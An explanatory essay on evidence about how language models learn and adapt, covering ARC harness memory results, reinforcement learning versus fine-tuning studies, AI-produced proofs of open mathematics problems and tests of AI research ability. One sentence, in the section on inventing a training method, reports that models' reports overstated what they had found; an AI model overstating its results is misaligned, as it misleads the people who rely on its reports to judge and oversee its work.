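The clearest evidence on memory comes from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. With the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write, whereas the provider's harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and summaries of old material. News reports compared 62.7% with 99.9%, but those scores came from different reasoning settings. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

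| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the earlier reasoning and summaries added 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. The amount of reasoning per move mattered a lot when the model had to rebuild its understanding from its own notes, but hardly at all when it could continue from where it had stopped. The provider's harness also cost less at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved.

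With the standard harness, the low setting scored worse than no reasoning, possibly because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into visible notes, which that harness preserves. The model that scored 96.7% in the last row may therefore still have reasoned in its notes. The comparison also cannot separate the benefit of the old reasoning from that of the summaries, because the provider's harness adds both.

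Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. But her headline goes too far. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the standard harness than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its provider's harness, even though GPT-5.6 Sol played the easier public games.

It is also debatable which harness is fairer. People playing these games remember what they were thinking two moves ago, and nobody would call this outside help. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness, and a common interface makes different companies' models easier to compare. With memory restored, even the older GPT-5.6 Sol could finish all six levels of cd82, according to OpenAI, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

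GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, and these give some idea of what it had learned. In one game it recorded "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", which matches each operation to the place on the screen that performs it. Another note gave the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying.

GPT-6 Astra went further when a third harness, PRO-LONG, let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what had happened on the screen. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with the human results, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

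Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, saw support for his position in these notes. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums contributor gleem quotes him as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates such models, though he wanted to see more.

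Marcus's reading fits the notes, but a neural network trained on text wrote them, without a separate engineered symbolic component. Both Marcus and his opponents could reasonably cite the result as support. The models' robustness is unknown. ARC's games are deterministic, so one failed prediction is enough to refute a rule. An employee who learns that an inspector usually rejects a form shouldn't discard that rule after one exception, but a program that checks for exact agreement would discard it.

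*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether a system improves as it plays 15 games in sequence, with another 10 games held out. Stored notes saved effort on tests the system had already seen, but not on the held-out games. This evidence is early, since AI agents wrote the games and nobody has tried them on people, but it suggests that notes can preserve facts about a particular game without making the system better at learning the next one. Patel wanted a podcast assistant to improve in that second way over six months.

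### Whether training taught the adaptation

Supporters of Chollet's position cite the history of ARC as evidence. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that every top team in the 2024 contest used test-time adaptation, either searching for an answer or updating weights, and concludes that progress required more than larger models. In March 2026, base models that could not reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

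Those weak scores show that a model needs to work on the puzzle before it answers. They are weaker evidence against pre-training, because a base model that answers at once lacks both the later training and the chance to write out its steps. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model either, but it found the rule for half of Greenblatt's puzzles when it could write programs and see their results.

The opposing argument is that training produced the ability to adapt. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, returning to Kalamang. They trained two small models to translate 11 other languages, with dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar in every prompt. They trained one version of each model by supervised fine-tuning on reference translations and another by reinforcement learning, which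 gave a higher reward the closer the translation was to the reference. Both versions then translated from English into Kalamang and four more languages from unrelated families, none of them included in this training.

| Qwen model with 4 billion weights | Trained languages (Romansh) | Five new languages | Five new languages, no reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 18 | 13 |
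| After supervised fine-tuning | 60 | 9 | 14 |
| After reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 | 12 |

(Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference translation.)

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best results on languages the model had practised, but halved the model's score on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score on new languages by half. That whole gain disappeared when the researchers removed the reference material, so the model had become better at using a dictionary and examples, and had not learned the new languages themselves. Translations into the new languages remained poor, and grammar passages again helped much less than dictionary entries or example sentences. Still, these results are good evidence that training can teach a model to adapt, and that the wrong kind of training can make it worse at adapting.

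The two positions are therefore compatible, because a model adapts at test time but can learn how to adapt during training. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with Chollet that heavy training on generated ARC puzzles shows skill, not intelligence. That objection is harder to apply when practice on Romansh and Gyeli helps with Kalamang, although every task was still translation from the same kind of prompt.

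A further dispute is about which stage of training deserves the credit. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

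pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. It solves about five with one attempt each, but nearly all with 128 attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on 70 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model solves about 63 problems on the first attempt but can never solve more than 70.

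Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new solutions.

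A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 1,024 times would produce the right one at least once about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues reduced this problem by reading the reasoning behind some of the correct answers and including programming tasks, where lucky guesses are rarer.

The main reply is that the training they studied was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In some areas of mathematics where it was already strong, the starting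 model still matched or beat the trained one when both were given extra attempts. The starting model had already learned from a larger reasoning model, so it was not strictly a base model. Small models trained from scratch on word problems also gained new abilities from reinforcement learning when the problems were at the right difficulty.

Sharpening an ability is hard to distinguish from adding one when the model's starting probability of success is tiny. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70% with GPT-4o. Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% on a different set of ARC puzzles with six attempts at each. The two models differed in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison is rough. But if training turns a solution that appears once in a million attempts into one that appears most of the time, people can use the model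 for something they couldn't before, unless they already had a way to check a million answers.

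## Research problems nobody had solved

Apart from the old ciphers, every test described so far used questions that somebody could already answer. An open research problem has no known solution, so the solution cannot be in the training data, and developers cannot have paid people to write it out for practice. In 2026 language models began to solve such problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including several of the most famous.

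Sometimes a problem counts as open only because nobody has noticed the solution in an old paper. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found published solutions that the keeper of a list of those problems did not know about. An overlooked solution is very unlikely when specialists have worked on a problem for decades. The training data could still have supplied the methods, and we have to look at the proofs to judge whether they are new chains of old operations.

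### Points one unit apart

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit gives more pairs. Each grid point has 12 others at a distance of 5 (four along the axes, and eight that are 3 steps one way and 4 the other), which makes about 6n pairs, and 24 at a distance of √325, which makes about 12n.

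Larger grids allow even better choices, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The model refuted the conjecture by proving that this fails for some fixed ε. According to a column from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the number theorist Will Sawin then showed that ε can be more than 0.014. That is a small gain, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

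The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers calling it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The MAA column says that the model used ideas mathematicians had already written about, and that it succeeded by assuming Erdős was wrong and trying known approaches until one worked. In both accounts, the model combined existing methods in a new way.

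The assumption that Erdős was wrong is significant because GPT-4, when decoding ciphers, had tended to replace correct but unlikely answers with more likely ones. A model with that habit would be expected to side with Erdős. OpenAI's later work on matrix multiplication also went against expert opinion. If a method takes n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced this factor to 7. In October and November 2026, OpenAI's AI-written proofs established that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which means doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues were extremely confident the exponent was 2. He had not expected a proof of any higher value to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the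 question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

### A new code for Unique Games

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles with many constraints. In one example, each unknown has a value from 0 to 6, and each constraint fixes the difference between two unknowns, such as x − y = 3, where counting wraps round from 6 to 0. The constraints are called unique because once we know x, only one value of y is possible. If all the constraints can hold at once, we can easily solve the puzzle by guessing one value, using the constraints to work out the others, and trying another guess if they conflict. This takes at most seven guesses in a connected puzzle.

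The method fails if even 1% of the constraints are wrong, because an error in one carries through to every value worked out after it. The conjecture implies that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. By 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had proved a version in which about half the constraints can hold, instead of 99%, as Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains.

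OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs in this field often use a code, which stores a value with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. The standard "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a value. For ten possible values, this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits.

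Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, read the paper the day it was released. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, published her reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike either the long code or the later short code. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and steps that did not seem to make sense. She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

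Moshkovitz's judgement is the best evidence of invention in these cases, because she knows which codes the field had tried. But it is a first impression of a very obscure paper. A recursive construction builds large objects from smaller ones of the same kind, so closer study may reveal more familiar parts. Human methods were advancing too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when rumours of the AI proof began to spread.

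### Riemann's hypothesis and what Alpöge contributed

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected irregularities in their distribution to the zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals zero) and suggested that all the relevant zeros lie on one line, with real part ½. If they do, a simple prediction of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly √x. For the primes below 10¹⁶, that would be an error of at most roughly 100 million in a count of about 279 trillion.

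A partial result in OpenAI's October release ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits the error to about x^(7/8), or 100 trillion in the same example. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result still surprised experts, and they quote a mathematician who said that nobody had imagined proving this much without proving the whole hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

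Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November 2026, made with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of his account. The starting point was an argument by Sergei Stepanov that works for an easier version of the problem. In simplified form:

1. To show that an equation has few solutions, construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution.
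2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d solutions.
3. If the polynomial has a repeated zero at each solution, with multiplicity m, there are at most d/m. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, the limit falls from 1,000 solutions to 100.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. He and Claude then considered chains of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would imitate one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means about a thousand lifts in a row if X is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he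 acknowledges having little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps.

Alpöge chose the problem, supplied the analogy and steered the work, while Claude contributed at least one central idea and most of the technical detail. His timeline covers about six weeks, starting with a result OpenAI released on 6 October. That result was so recent that Claude had probably not seen it in pre-training and presumably had to work with it in context. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reporting that contrasts these rounds of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

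Nobody has reported what Claude would have done without Alpöge. Anthropic described an attempt in August 2026 in which Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but produced a smaller result about the zeros. The later success could be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model, the October result, or all three.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, which established that the theorem is true but didn't explain why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Until mathematicians understand the argument, they can judge its originality only provisionally.

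### Recombining and inventing

Whether a proof is a recombination or an invention depends partly on what counts as a piece. If the pieces are the basic logical steps that Lean accepts, every proof written in Lean is a recombination, whether a person or a machine found it. If the pieces are the standard techniques of a field, the unit distance disproof looks like a recombination and the Unique Games code looks like an invention. Mathematicians usually reserve the word "invention" for a new object or method that others can reuse. Some of the AI results already meet part of that test. Four other papers in the October release cite the partial Riemann result, and Alpöge built on another result from the same release.

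In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely proofs draw on different fields. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and counted how often a step in one field used a step from another. The Riemann proof had the widest range, covering the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links crossed between fields. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in it. His measurements are rough, because he is not a mathematician and software assigned the steps to fields largely by file names. But they are consistent with the view of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio. Torres cites him as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

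Zador compares this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. The comparison makes the task sound too mechanical, because a proof that involved just 40 decisions with ten reasonable options each would have 10⁴⁰ possible routes. A model has to be very good at picking out the promising ones, and it must have acquired much of that ability in training.

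Recombination alone would also matter in the dispute between Patel and Chollet. Chollet complained in 2024 that language models combined their building blocks only shallowly, but a chain of √X theta lifts inside a 17-million-line proof is not a shallow combination, even if every block turns out to be old. Inventing a block that can't be made by combining old ones would be a further achievement, and ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test for something like it.

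### How many problems, and which kind

The recent rise in solved problems goes beyond a few spectacular proofs, which could be flukes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That six-month total is higher than the total for 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

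Skill at finding counterexamples doesn't seem to explain most of the AI results. A computer may refute a general claim by trying candidates until it finds one counterexample, whereas proving the claim requires an argument that covers every case. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release. Even the unit distance disproof required the model to prove something about arbitrarily large numbers of points, so finding an arrangement of a few points wouldn't have been enough.

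### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at inventing new ways to train AI. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' reports also overstated what they had found.

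This apparent failure to invent also involved other skills. Two newer models already knew of the human technique and did better, but they did not fully solve the task either, so some of the difficulty evidently lay in making the technique work. The comparison is also severe because researchers publish the methods that succeed. The models were therefore competing with one of the better results from a large community, not with a typical researcher given the same budget. A test of one technique is also weak evidence about others.

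Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and the original researchers may be hard to please, though they are also best placed to notice a shallow answer.

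Claude Opus 5.5 did well on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tests choosing experiments separately from running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the rest. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. For every 23 hours of processor time the expert's experiments needed, the model's needed about 10. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, because it measures how much a system learns from limited experience.

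Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models at the start would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the experts. Results on AI research may therefore go out of date quickly, and the models that failed Epoch's test were not the newest when it appeared. Still, a researcher who can pick informative experiments on a given question may not think of the idea that makes a new method work.

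### Why mathematics has gone better

Proofs are easier to check than training methods. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one in 3,000 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out cheaply. Testing a training method requires training a model with it, often several times because the results vary by chance. At $500 per trial, 3,000 attempts would cost $1.5 million. Mathematics meets Chollet and colleagues' two conditions for automation, enough knowledge and checkable answers, better than almost any other subject.

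Checking alone cannot explain the results, though. A proof checker gives a model no signal about whether a half-finished proof is on the right track, whereas a training experiment returns a score that can improve gradually. Also, only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate.

Huge searches do not explain most of the results either. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which is very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the partial Riemann result, though. An agent can try many ideas in three hours, but a mathematician can also try many in several years, and nobody had solved these problems.

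The published successes also leave out many failures. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost of each result to about eleven times the figure above. However many failures there are, anyone who claims that language models cannot solve problems without a stored solution still has to explain every success. But estimating how often a model will succeed on the next problem requires counting the failures and knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

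Companies might also gain fame from problems that happen to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks this worry is reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the test. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035. This answers the worry well for one problem, but P versus NP is just as famous and remains open.

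### What the proofs leave uncertain

None of these results came from a controlled experiment. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can search the training data of their unreleased models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the Unique Games code resembles something in an obscure paper, or whether Claude's training data included a long chain of theta lifts used for another purpose.

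Citations in the finished proofs don't settle this, because a model can cite a paper it did not need, as Moshkovitz complained, or use an idea without citing its source. Tracing the proofs back to human-written documents would not be enough either, because these models may well have trained on many proofs that no person wrote.

The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the papers on a key technique, or without any mathematics after a certain year, and see whether it still found the proof. For a leading model, that would be very expensive. The companies could much more cheaply run their existing models on the Riemann problem many more times, without Alpöge's hints or without the October result, and publish how often the models fail.
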